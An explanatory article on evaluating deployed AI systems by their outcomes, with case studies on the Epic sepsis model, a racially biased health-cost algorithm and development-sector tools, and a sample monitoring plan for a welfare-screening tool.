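# Judging AI systems by their results in use: outcome measurement, equity audits, monitoring and learning from incidents

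## What it means to judge an AI system by its outcomes

Measuring an AI system's outcomes means finding out what happens to people, or to the organisation using the system, once it is in use. An *outcome* might be a treated illness or a wrongly stopped benefit. Testing is narrower because it examines only the system's *output*, which may be a score, a recommendation, an answer or an action, under conditions that the tester controls. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction and places benchmark scores (results on standardised test questions) on the output side. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) instead distinguishes first-order effects, such as whether an answer is accurate or toxic, from second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of people using the system.

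The organisation that builds a system is its *developer*, and the one that puts it to use is its *deployer*. *Deployment* means the system in real use, with its users, rules and surroundings. The developer normally holds the test results, but outcomes happen where the deployer works and will probably go unrecorded unless the deployer records them.

### From alert to patient

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality, according to earlier research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), so hospitals want early warning. Epic Systems, a large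 American vendor of health-record software, sells a model that uses each patient's record to compute a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The hospital picks a threshold, and a score that reaches it raises an alert.

An accuracy figure measures only the system's output, the alert. For the alert to help a patient, a nurse or doctor has to see it, take it seriously enough to re-examine the patient, and find an infection that the staff had not already suspected. They then have to give antibiotics earlier than they otherwise would have, and the earlier dose has to make a difference to that patient.

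How an alert reaches staff is part of the deployment too. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises an evaluation of a different Epic score, for general deterioration, in which the alert automatically summoned the hospital's rapid response team. This was associated with fewer inpatient deaths and more call-outs. Something else may have lowered the deaths, but nobody could have predicted this result from the score's accuracy alone.

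The model can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is an alert for a patient who does not have sepsis, and a *false negative* is a patient with sepsis who gets no alert. Lowering the alert threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model flags.

### The Epic sepsis model, 2018 to 2026

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against the records of 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%.

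At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, nearly one in five. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, or 67%. About 12% of the alerted patients had sepsis. The most relevant figure for outcomes is 183, the number of patients the model caught who had not received timely antibiotics from staff. The hospital would therefore have had to respond to alerts in about 38 hospitalisations to reach one patient whose treatment the alert might have improved.

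Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, much better than the 0.63 the Michigan team found. AUC, the usual measure for such models, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

Epic and the Michigan researchers had measured different things, as the University of Michigan account explains, and Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Both are *proxies*, quantities measured in place of the one that matters, and a model can predict a proxy well and still mislead its users. Here, Epic's approach gave the model credit for recognising sepsis that doctors had already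 recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that federal agencies use, and dropped scores that came after a clinician had acted.

Epic disputed the conclusion. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, an Epic spokesperson said that the system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives, that a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina had linked it to a 4% reduction in sepsis mortality, and that the Michigan researchers had set a low alert threshold, which would produce more false positives. A low threshold could explain false positives, but it should also have caught most of the sepsis, and the system failed to flag two thirds of it. The AUC does not depend on the threshold.

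A fairer objection is that Michigan was one hospital system, and perhaps one where sepsis was hard to predict. The first version of Epic's sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital can tune on its own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. This time the researchers' results agreed with the vendor's. They found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, and Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86. The old version, running in the background on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. Yet by Epic's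 count, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, while 95 were using the new one.

### Where a good score stops mattering

Whether staff can trust an AI system with an AUC as high as 0.92 depends heavily on the *base rate*, meaning how common the condition is among the patients being scored. The table shows this for two of the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied. It applies their published rates to 10,000 patients at each, with the threshold set so that the model catches 60% of cases.

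| | Oregon Health & Science University | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Patients with sepsis | 640 | 180 |
| Cases caught | 384 | 108 |
| Share of other patients flagged wrongly | 12% | 4% |
| False positives | 1,123 | 393 |
| Share of flagged patients who have sepsis | 25% | 22% |

(The published shares in the last row, calculated from unrounded rates, are 26% and 20%.) MetroHealth has the better AUC and a third of the false-alarm rate, but an alert there is still slightly less likely to be correct, because sepsis is much rarer among its patients.

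The result also depends on what the evaluator counts. Most studies take one score per patient, usually the highest, but staff receive a stream of alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed the model's second version both per patient and hour by hour, using the same 31,951 hospitalisations near Boston. The per-patient analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed it, the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86. The hourly analysis checked whether a high recent score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. This gave an AUC of 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

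They also simulated a common remedy for alert fatigue, muting further alerts for eight hours after the first. The AUC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because early false alarms muted later alerts that would have been correct.

This hospital network used the model without local tuning, and the gap may be smaller elsewhere. Dutta and colleagues studied a locally trained copy at Mass General Brigham, another Boston-area system, and found 0.89 per patient and 0.84 per prediction, though they counted slightly differently.

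The timing of the scores also matters. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) reports that Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist, suspects the data feeding the first version encode clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. A blood culture order, for instance, is a sign that a doctor is already worried. Dutta and colleagues cite a test by Kamran and colleagues in which the first version's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, which is worse than guessing, when only scores from before treatment began were counted. The second version did much better, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90 at the four health systems before any sign of clinical suspicion.

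These figures don't show whether fewer patients die. That requires the *counterfactual*, what would have happened to the same patients without the system. Nobody can observe this directly, so evaluators often use a *baseline* instead, the recorded results from before the system was introduced. Dutta and colleagues could find only one study of better outcomes with the Epic model, and it made this kind of before-and-after comparison. It reported 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis after the alert was introduced.

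They give it little weight. The study found its sepsis patients through billing codes, and hospitals tend to notice milder cases during a sepsis campaign. Suppose 20 of 100 recorded sepsis patients die in one year. If the next year is the same except that staff also record 50 mild cases, and all 50 of those patients recover, the death rate falls from 20% to 13% without anyone having been saved. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not design their study to measure the second version's effect on deaths, and both teams call for research that does.

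### What monitoring after launch covers

Because outputs and outcomes can differ this much, someone has to keep checking the system after launch. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-4, surveys how organisations do this. It defines "post-deployment" as the period after a system enters at least partial working operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement in that period, continuous or not. It sorts monitoring into six categories. In the table, the questions in the middle column follow those in the report, and the examples on the right apply them to a sepsis alert.

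| Category | Question | Example for a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Does it still catch the share of cases it caught at launch? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Does every ward get a new score every 15 minutes? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Do nurses read the alerts or click them away? |
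| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Could someone tamper with the records behind the score? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Does the hospital's use of patient data meet privacy law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do alerts in hundreds of hospitals drive up antibiotic use? |

Patient survival has no row of its own. It could fall under functionality if the hospital has defined "as intended" in terms of survival rather than accuracy, a choice left to the deployer. Rao and colleagues also limit their scope to the system and the components that interact with it directly, leaving out societal indicators, broad economic trends and the spread of AI models. A hospital could therefore complete all six kinds of monitoring without learning how AI is affecting health care as a whole.

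Their main finding is that the field lacks settled methods. They describe best practices, validated methodologies and even common terms as "nascent". Practitioners reported a shortage of trusted standards, agreed baselines and reliable correct answers to check a live system against. They also reported difficulty detecting drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or in how its outputs relate to outcomes.

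The evidence for this comes from a review of 87 papers and from three workshops held in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 participants. Two reviewers sorted the statements into themes, working from notes because nobody recorded the sessions. The document is good evidence of what practitioners find hard, but it did not test whether any monitoring method works. It mainly concerns generative AI, so some of the gaps may be less severe for a maker of hospital risk scores. Participants brought up human factors proportionately more often than the papers did, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that research has neglected the subject. The sepsis case is consistent with this, since there is plenty of evidence on the model's accuracy and very little on what staff did with the alerts.

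### Three layers of evidence

*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) sorts what an organisation knows about a system into three kinds. *Abstract* knowledge is about what a model can do in principle, and comes from benchmarks and similar tests. *Contextual* knowledge is about what happened in a particular setting, and comes from audits, pilots, user research and incident reports. *Systematic* knowledge is about effects that build up across many organisations and over time, and comes from long-running field studies and monitoring at several sites. Schwartz and Waters compare the three to a laboratory result, a doctor's case report and disease surveillance across a population.

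Their example is a field study of generative AI at work. Benchmark results alone might lead a manager to expect productivity gains, but researchers who observed the employees found them working on several AI-assisted tasks at once and taking on a wider range of duties, which made their work more intense and fragmented. This contextual knowledge is enough for the manager of that workplace to act on, but it cannot show whether the same thing happens in other firms, or who gains and loses over several years.

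By this scheme, Epic's original AUC was abstract knowledge and the Michigan study was contextual. The comparison of four health systems came closer to the systematic layer, but it ran for only two to eighteen months at each site and measured accuracy rather than patients' health. Schwartz and Waters are also arguing for their own evaluation programme, FRAME, which would study panels of remote participants using commercial systems on realistic tasks. Those conditions are closer to real use than a benchmark, but still not close to those of a hospital ward.

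### What tests before launch do better

Tests before launch have advantages, and Schwartz and Waters themselves call benchmarks scalable and still necessary. A test can run thousands of cases through a system quickly and cheaply, and run the same cases through a rival system for comparison. It can also include situations too rare or dangerous to wait for. Above all, a wrong answer in a test harms nobody, whereas outcome data on a harmful system can be collected only after people have been exposed to it.

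Tests can also give a cleaner measurement than live use. Once a sepsis alert is live, it may prompt doctors to order the very cultures and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues name this as a weakness of their study, although sepsis rates at the four systems did not rise after the switch. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the model on 198,494 real patient encounters without showing clinicians the results.

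The silent run also showed that the results depended heavily on how sepsis was defined. Under three standard definitions, the same scores gave AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94, and the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. A hospital can learn all this and reject a poor model before any false alarms reach nurses, but a silent run can't show how nurses would have responded.

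## Turning a stated value into something that can be measured

Even for sepsis, which has published clinical definitions, the choice of definition changed the results of a silent run. Values such as fairness or dignity are harder to measure. They are *constructs*, abstract qualities that people can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can. Before an organisation can tell whether its AI system serves a stated value, someone has to decide which observable things will count as evidence.

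Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a scheme from political science for making that decision openly. It starts with the *background concept*, everything people might mean by a word. Evaluators narrow this to a *systematised concept*, an explicit definition tied to observable things. They then build *measurement instruments*, such as questionnaires or scoring rules, to produce the measurements. Wallach, Desai and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. They pick the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, list patterns such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and count how often each pattern appears in a system's answers. Because the list is explicit, a colleague can raise a specific objection, such as that it leaves out common slurs, which would be hard to do if the only definition were the word "demeaning".

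Evaluators often try to measure a value without first defining it. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) gives the example of instructions that ask crowdworkers to label outputs as stereotyping or not before anyone has defined stereotyping.

### From the sentence to a result that would refute it

Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, begin a stage earlier, with what people in a workplace say matters to them. Their example is hypothetical. A publicly owned rail operator wants an AI tool to rank applicants for the safety-critical job of rail operations controller, with a chatbot that recruiters can question about candidates. Suppose this operator has also promised to treat applicants fairly. Putting the two schemes together gives a procedure of six steps. (The definition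 and numbers are illustrative, since Holmes and colleagues stop short of final metrics.)

1. Copy out the organisation's own sentence: "We treat applicants fairly."
2. Name who is owed what. The operator might decide that every applicant who could do the controller's job is owed a real chance of an interview. A promise to give every applicant a reason for rejection would be a different debt and would need its own measure.
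3. Define the concept. Fair screening could mean that equally able applicants are equally likely to reach an interview, whatever their sex, age or ethnicity.
4. Choose indicators. Nobody can observe ability in an application form, so the operator needs a stand-in. Experienced controllers could rate a random sample of applications, including some that the tool ranked low, without seeing the ranking or the names. The indicator is then the share of applicants rated "able" who get an interview.
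5. Set the comparison and the threshold. The operator compares that share between men and women, and with the baseline from before the tool arrived. A common rule of thumb puts the limit at 80% of the better-off group's rate. If 40% of able men and 30% of able women get interviews, the ratio is 75% and the operator has missed its own mark.
6. Write down, before launch, what result would show that the value is not being served. For example: "If the ratio is below 80% over six months of applications, we are not treating applicants fairly, and we will stop using the ranking until we know why."

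The last step is the most useful. If managers cannot think of any result that would make them sign such a sentence, the definition is too loose and they need to revise it. The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) uses a similar sequence, from values through criteria and indicators to observables.

Holmes and colleagues add a *linking mechanism*, an account of how the system's behaviour leads to the outcome. The recruiters they describe work under time pressure and are starting to trust the top-ranked candidates by default. An operator that knows this will also record how often recruiters override the ranking and in which direction, which tests of the model alone could not show.

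### Checking an indicator before relying on it

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that many of the harms people blame on algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct, meaning an abstract concept, and the quantity used to measure it. Jacobs and Wallach recommend two kinds of test from the social sciences. A measure is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same answer. It has *construct validity* to the extent that it measures what its users take it to measure. They list seven aspects of validity and treat it as a matter of degree rather than pass or fail.

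The easiest way to check a measure is to repeat it. Many American school districts rate teachers with "value-added" models, which infer a teacher's effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores. Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A teacher's skill is very unlikely to change that much in a year, so the score was probably measuring something else.

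Repeating the measurement would also have exposed a fault in Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The system added up the wages a claimant received in a one-month window that began when they submitted their claim. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could receive both payments in one window, and the system would then count their monthly income as £2,000 and cut their benefit. If the developers had moved the start of the window by a few days and rerun the calculation, they would have seen the income figure change while the claimant's job stayed the same.

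Another check is to ask what the indicator leaves out (*content validity*). COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This definition counts false arrests as reoffending and misses every crime that leads to no arrest.

An evaluator can also compare the indicator with independent evidence (*convergent validity*). For example, Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, got a low value-added score despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents. The comparison only helps if the other evidence is sound. Two risk tools that both rely on arrests will probably agree, so comparing them won't reveal the flaw they share.

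Another check is to see what else varies with the indicator (*discriminant validity*). One widely used value-added model consistently gave lower scores to teachers at schools with more poor pupils, more non-white pupils and more pupils still learning English. Jacobs and Wallach think it far more likely that the scores reflected inequalities in society than that better teachers avoided those schools. They also count the consequences of using a measure as part of its validity. A noisy score may do much more damage when a district uses it to dismiss teachers than when it appears in a research paper.

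The rail operator could apply most of this to its controllers' ratings. It could ask them to rate the same applications again a month later, and check whether the ratings correlate more strongly with polished writing than with relevant experience. If it replaced the controllers with a language model to save money, the model's ratings would need the same checks. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as judges.

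### Health spending as a stand-in for illness

The best-documented failure of an indicator comes from American health care. Many health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex conditions extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. The help is expensive, so health systems use an algorithm to choose who gets it. Their stated value would be something like "extra help goes to the patients who need it most".

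*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used of these algorithms at a large academic hospital. Unlike most outside auditors, the researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity its developer had trained it to predict, and data on the patients' later health. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors were prompted to consider enrolling their patients who were above the 55th.

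The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending the following year. The hospital treated this prediction as a measure of need. Sicker people do cost more to treat on average, and cost was the industry's standard target.

The audit compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. If the score measured need equally well for both groups, they would have been about equally ill. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney function at the same score.

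To see how many people this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer cut-off. They took the White patient just above the threshold and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients nearest the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

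The bias appears only in a comparison of patients with equal need. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so an auditor who compared only those two figures might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them.

### Why accurate predictions did not help

The algorithm predicted patients' costs well. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, and the two groups' costs were roughly equal at every other score level too. An evaluator who tested the predictions against spending would have found almost no racial bias.

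The problem was that Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of these patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers that come with poverty, such as transport and work commitments, and to distrust of doctors or discrimination by them.

Better prediction could not have fixed this. Suppose, in round numbers, that a White patient with four chronic conditions costs $10,000 a year, a Black patient with the same four costs $8,200, and each further condition adds $1,800 for either. A Black patient would then need five conditions to reach $10,000. An algorithm that predicted spending perfectly would reproduce this gap, giving the White patient with four conditions and the Black patient with five the same score.

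The remedy was to change the *label*, the quantity the algorithm learns to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new versions on the same kind of data, again excluding race, and looked at the patients each one placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
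| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three versions perform fairly similarly on the usual measures, and a developer could defend any of them. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom, though it stays well short of 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, while a real algorithm has to predict them, so 46.5% is better read as an indication of the size of the gap than as a target that a new label would reach.

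Doctors' judgement did little to correct the low share of Black patients enrolled. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of risk. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patient records. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This reduction was measured on existing records, and the manufacturer still had to build the new label into the product.

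The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy. A condition enters the record only after someone diagnoses it, and the Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than the White patients (4.3 a year against 4.9), so the count may understate how ill the Black patients were. The blood tests show the same gap without relying on diagnoses. The audit also did not test the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme. Testing it would have required comparing patients in the programme with similar patients who did not get the help.

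### Four levels, from the model to the outcome

Few developers can link their system to years of medical records. Abrol, Chia and colleagues, in *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, set out the kinds of evidence that a team can gather as its product matures. The framework comes from three organisations: The Agency Fund, which runs an accelerator for nonprofits building AI products; the Center for Global Development, a think tank; and J-PAL, a research network known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes. It has four levels:

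1. Model: does the AI behave as intended?
2. Product: do people use it, and keep using it?
3. User: does it change what they think, feel or do?
4. Outcome: are they healthier, better educated or better off than they would have been without it?

The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation* applies all four to FarmerChat, a product built by the organisation Digital Green. FarmerChat advises about 1.6 million small farmers in six countries on crops, livestock and pests.

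At the model level, Digital Green compares FarmerChat's answers with ideal ones. On one set of crop questions, extra training raised recall, the share of correct responses that the model retrieved, from 0.26 to just over 0.5. The model still missed nearly half of the correct responses.

At the product level, sign-up completion rose by 21% after the team removed a lengthy registration form. Queries went up by 31% when a phone company waived data charges. Users who opened the app's visual stories had longer sessions, which might mean they were interested or confused.

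The evidence about users comes from a survey in Kenya, in which around seven in ten said they had taken practical action on their farms because of the advice. Farmers may tell interviewers what they think they want to hear. Even if every answer is true, the figure is good news only if the advice was right, so the recall score still matters.

Digital Green is running randomised trials with the International Food Policy Research Institute and the University of Bordeaux, but there are no results yet, so nobody knows whether FarmerChat improves harvests or incomes. Digital Green's chief executive, who co-wrote the account, acknowledges in it that survey answers are no substitute for a trial. Letrus, an AI platform in Brazil that gives students feedback on their essays, already has results from a randomised evaluation, in which its users scored higher on national writing tests than students without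 it.

The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) sets minimum requirements for each level of evaluation. Before deployment, a team should have 30 to 50 test questions with ideal answers, at least one safety metric and a pass mark for each metric. At the user level, the team needs at least one early warning of harm and a check against evidence from outside the product. An outcome study needs a comparison group and enough people to show results for subgroups such as women.

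Fuletra and You (2026), in *How AI evaluation works in practice*, interviewed organisations that build these products and found that they started with whichever risk worried them most instead of working through the levels in order. Most judged impact through proxies, because outcomes take years to appear and trials cost more than a small organisation can afford. Adalat AI, which makes tools for courts with large backlogs, treats productivity gains as a proxy for justice. That may be reasonable, but the hospital's use of spending looked reasonable too, and a court can clear cases faster by making worse decisions.

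IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* offers a compromise in which the team runs an impact evaluation early, relies on quick experiments and proxies while the product changes, and repeats the impact evaluation once the product has changed enough. The early evaluation also lets the team check whether its proxy moves with the outcome at all.

### What existing measures leave out

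An organisation may prefer to take some of its indicators from the research literature. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of adherence to ethical principles from 257 papers. About 90% of the measures concern fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and fairness alone accounts for 46%. Very few concern dignity, solidarity or responsibility.

Of the measures, 57% assess the model, 43% assess its output, and only 25% assess how users interact with that output (a measure can count more than once). Rismani and colleagues found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. Only a few papers, which tracked energy use or emissions, discussed how their measures could support long-term monitoring.

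The review covers computing research, mostly from 2017 to August 2023, so it misses companies' internal measures and most of the work on generative AI. The researchers also used judgement to match measures to harms, but the sampling is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. A deployer can use an existing fairness metric for its model but will probably have to build its own measure of what happens to applicants or patients.

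### Values that conflict, or are too vague to fail

The care-management programme was meant to help the sickest patients and also to save money, and the table of labels shows that these goals conflict. Choosing patients by chronic conditions instead of total costs captures more of the illness (14.8% against 10.5%) but less of the spending (12.1% against 16.5%). Managers have to decide which goal should give way, but measurement can show them how much of each goal they would give up. The manufacturer's combined label was a sensible compromise, but any such label weights health against money, and patients can't see that weighting unless someone publishes it.

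Definitions of a single value can also conflict. The dispute over COMPAS showed that two common definitions of fairness between groups can be impossible to satisfy together. Jacobs and Wallach regard such disputes as disagreements about values that people argue in mathematical terms, which makes it hardest for those most affected to take part.

The more common problem is vagueness, as in "we put people first", which is compatible with almost any result. A metric alone does not fix this, because it also needs a criterion for interpreting it, and only 27% of the measures that Rismani and colleagues found had an explicit one. If an organisation reports a "transparency score" of 0.7 without saying what score would be unacceptable, readers still cannot tell whether it is transparent enough.

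One objection to making evaluators state what result would count as failure is that it narrows the value. Fairness means more than a ratio of interview rates, and an operator could pass that test while treating applicants rudely. Jacobs and Wallach accept that one measure is unlikely to capture a contested concept, and ask only that evaluators say which understanding of it they are measuring, which seems right. A threshold on interview rates can show that the operator has broken part of its promise but not that it has kept all of it, and the organisation should not publish the result as proof that it has.

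### When people work to the indicator

Once rewards or penalties depend on an indicator, people have a reason to improve the number by any means available. When school districts tied resources and jobs to value-added scores, some schools manipulated the scores and teachers taught to the test. If the rail operator's managers have to keep the interview ratio above 80%, recruiters could likewise invite more women to interviews with no intention of hiring them.

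People can game a measure without bad intent. A product team that rewards itself for longer sessions may make its app more confusing, because confused users also stay longer. Self-reports can also distort a measurement. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which men and women both overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more. An evaluator who trusted these figures would overestimate the height difference between men and women.

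The best defence against gaming is to pair the indicator with another that would get worse if people gamed the first. For the rail operator, this could be the share of interviewed women who receive job offers, alongside the same share for men. Token interviews would raise the interview ratio but lower the women's offer rate. The Center for Global Development also recommends guardrail metrics for unintended harm and, for outcomes, validated assessments or administrative records in place of tests that people can game. An organisation can keep some checks out of anyone's performance targets, such as an unannounced reading of a few dozen rejected applications. Any indicator can still be gamed, so the validity checks need repeating after people have had time to adapt to it.

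### Who decides

Each step of the procedure involves a choice that favours someone. Wallach and colleagues see this as a reason to settle the definition before anyone builds the instruments. A rejected applicant who may have nothing to say about a statistical model can still judge whether fairness ought to mean that "equally able applicants are equally likely to reach an interview". Applicants can't make that judgement if the definition exists only in the code.

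Holmes and colleagues likewise want the process to include people whom the choice of criteria could disadvantage. They admit that many organisations lack the skills to run it, and that office politics can limit what people will say. They allow a language model to stand in for stakeholders when direct contact is difficult. This is risky because its output is only a guess at what those people would have said.

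Their own example shows how easily an evaluation can leave out the people affected. The longer analysis lists job candidates among the affected groups, but the sample brief at the end, which would guide the evaluation, lists recruiters, the hiring manager and a representative of operations as stakeholders, and no applicants. The brief includes questions about how often recruiters override the ranking and whether anyone records the overrides. It doesn't mention giving applicants a reason for being turned down or a way to contest the decision, though they would probably also want both.

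## What to put in place before launch

The rail operator needs to know applicants' sex to compare interview rates for men and women, and it needs rates recorded before the tool arrived to see whether they have changed. Most of the data an evaluation needs is easy to collect in advance and hard to reconstruct afterwards, as Amsterdam found when it lost the comparison for its welfare-screening model.

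Suppose a city in the European Union receives 1,000 applications for housing benefit a month and has promised that "everyone entitled to help gets it on time". Until now, caseworkers have chosen about 100 a month to investigate. The city is about to launch a tool that scores every application from 0 to 100 for the risk that it contains a serious error. Any application scoring 70 or more will go to an investigator, and the applicant will get no money until the investigation ends.

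### Six things that are hard to recover later

The city needs a baseline to tell whether the tool is better or worse than the caseworkers' judgement. If half of the people whose payments the tool holds turn out to be entitled to the money, that is still an improvement if the caseworkers' holds were wrong 60% of the time. The city can get some of these figures from old files, but only where someone recorded them in the same way as the tool's results will be recorded.

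The city also needs to count *exposure*, the total number of uses, decisions or people against which it measures harms. Thirty complaints about wrongful holds are alarming if the tool held 100 applications that month, but much less alarming if it held 1,000. Without this total, the city cannot tell whether harms are rising because the tool causes them more often or only because it is handling more cases.

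Each time the tool scores an application, a log should record the model version, the threshold, the input data, the score and the caseworker's decision. If wrongful holds double in March, the city can use the log to check whether the developer updated the model, a manager lowered the threshold or different people began to apply. For a general AI assistant, the log should also include the deployer's standing instructions and the documents and software the assistant could use, because a change to any of these can change its answers.

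Informal AI use can easily go unlogged. Will (2026) reports in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that in August 2026 the US National Archives advised federal agencies that record-keeping rules do not cover AI used for "personal convenience". If an agency treats a chatbot's summary of a case file as a convenience and keeps no record of it, nobody can later check whether the summary misled the caseworker.

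The outcome of a decision is often stored in a different database from the AI system's output. A tribunal might overturn a hold nine months after the tool produced the score, so both databases need to store the same application number. Otherwise the city can count its holds and lost appeals but cannot tell which scores were wrong. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) suggests that the main obstacle to evaluation in many US agencies may be missing links of this kind rather than a lack of legal authority.

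The city needs data on applicants' sex, age, ethnicity and disability, even if the tool doesn't use it, to check whether errors fall more heavily on some groups. Obermeyer and colleagues could audit the care-management algorithm only because the hospital had recorded patients' race. Asking for this information later works badly because people the city has wrongly investigated may not reply.

The last item is a comparison group of applicants whom the city handles the old way while it uses the tool for others. The city needs this group because a baseline cannot separate the tool's effect from other changes at the same time, such as a rise in rents. It could pick half its offices at random and start the tool there six months before the rest. The city has to plan this before launch, because no comparison group remains once every office uses the tool.

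A randomised trial in Colorado, which Ho and Martin helped to run, shows that comparing results only with a historical baseline can mislead. It tested a generative AI tool that helps staff establish the facts in benefit claims. Staff liked the tool and results improved on the baseline, but the trial found no time saving over the control group.

### A one-page monitoring plan

The city's plan could fit on one page. All the figures here are invented.

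| Indicator | Data source | Frequency | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of held applicants who were entitled to the money | Investigators' findings, corrected after appeals | Monthly, over the last three months | Above 66% (baseline 60%) |
| Entitled applicants who waited more than 40 days | Payments database | Weekly | More than 10 in a month (baseline 4) |
| Wrongful holds per 1,000 entitled applicants, by sex, age, ethnicity and disability | Holds linked to a separate file of group data | Every six months | Any group above 1.25 times the rate for everyone else |
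| Serious errors among applications the tool passed | Investigation of 20 passed applications a month, picked at random and paid on time | Every six months | More than 6 in 120 (baseline 2) |
| Applications scored and held, model version, threshold | The tool's log | Daily | More than 130 holds in a month, or any unannounced change |
| Complaints from held applicants | Phone line, letters, advice charities | Weekly | Three about the same problem |

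| Responsibility | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Authority to stop | Ana Ferreira, head of benefits, or her deputy can switch the tool off the same day without asking the developer. Every alarm reaches her within one working day, and she records her decision and her reasons. While the tool is off, caseworkers pick applications as before. |
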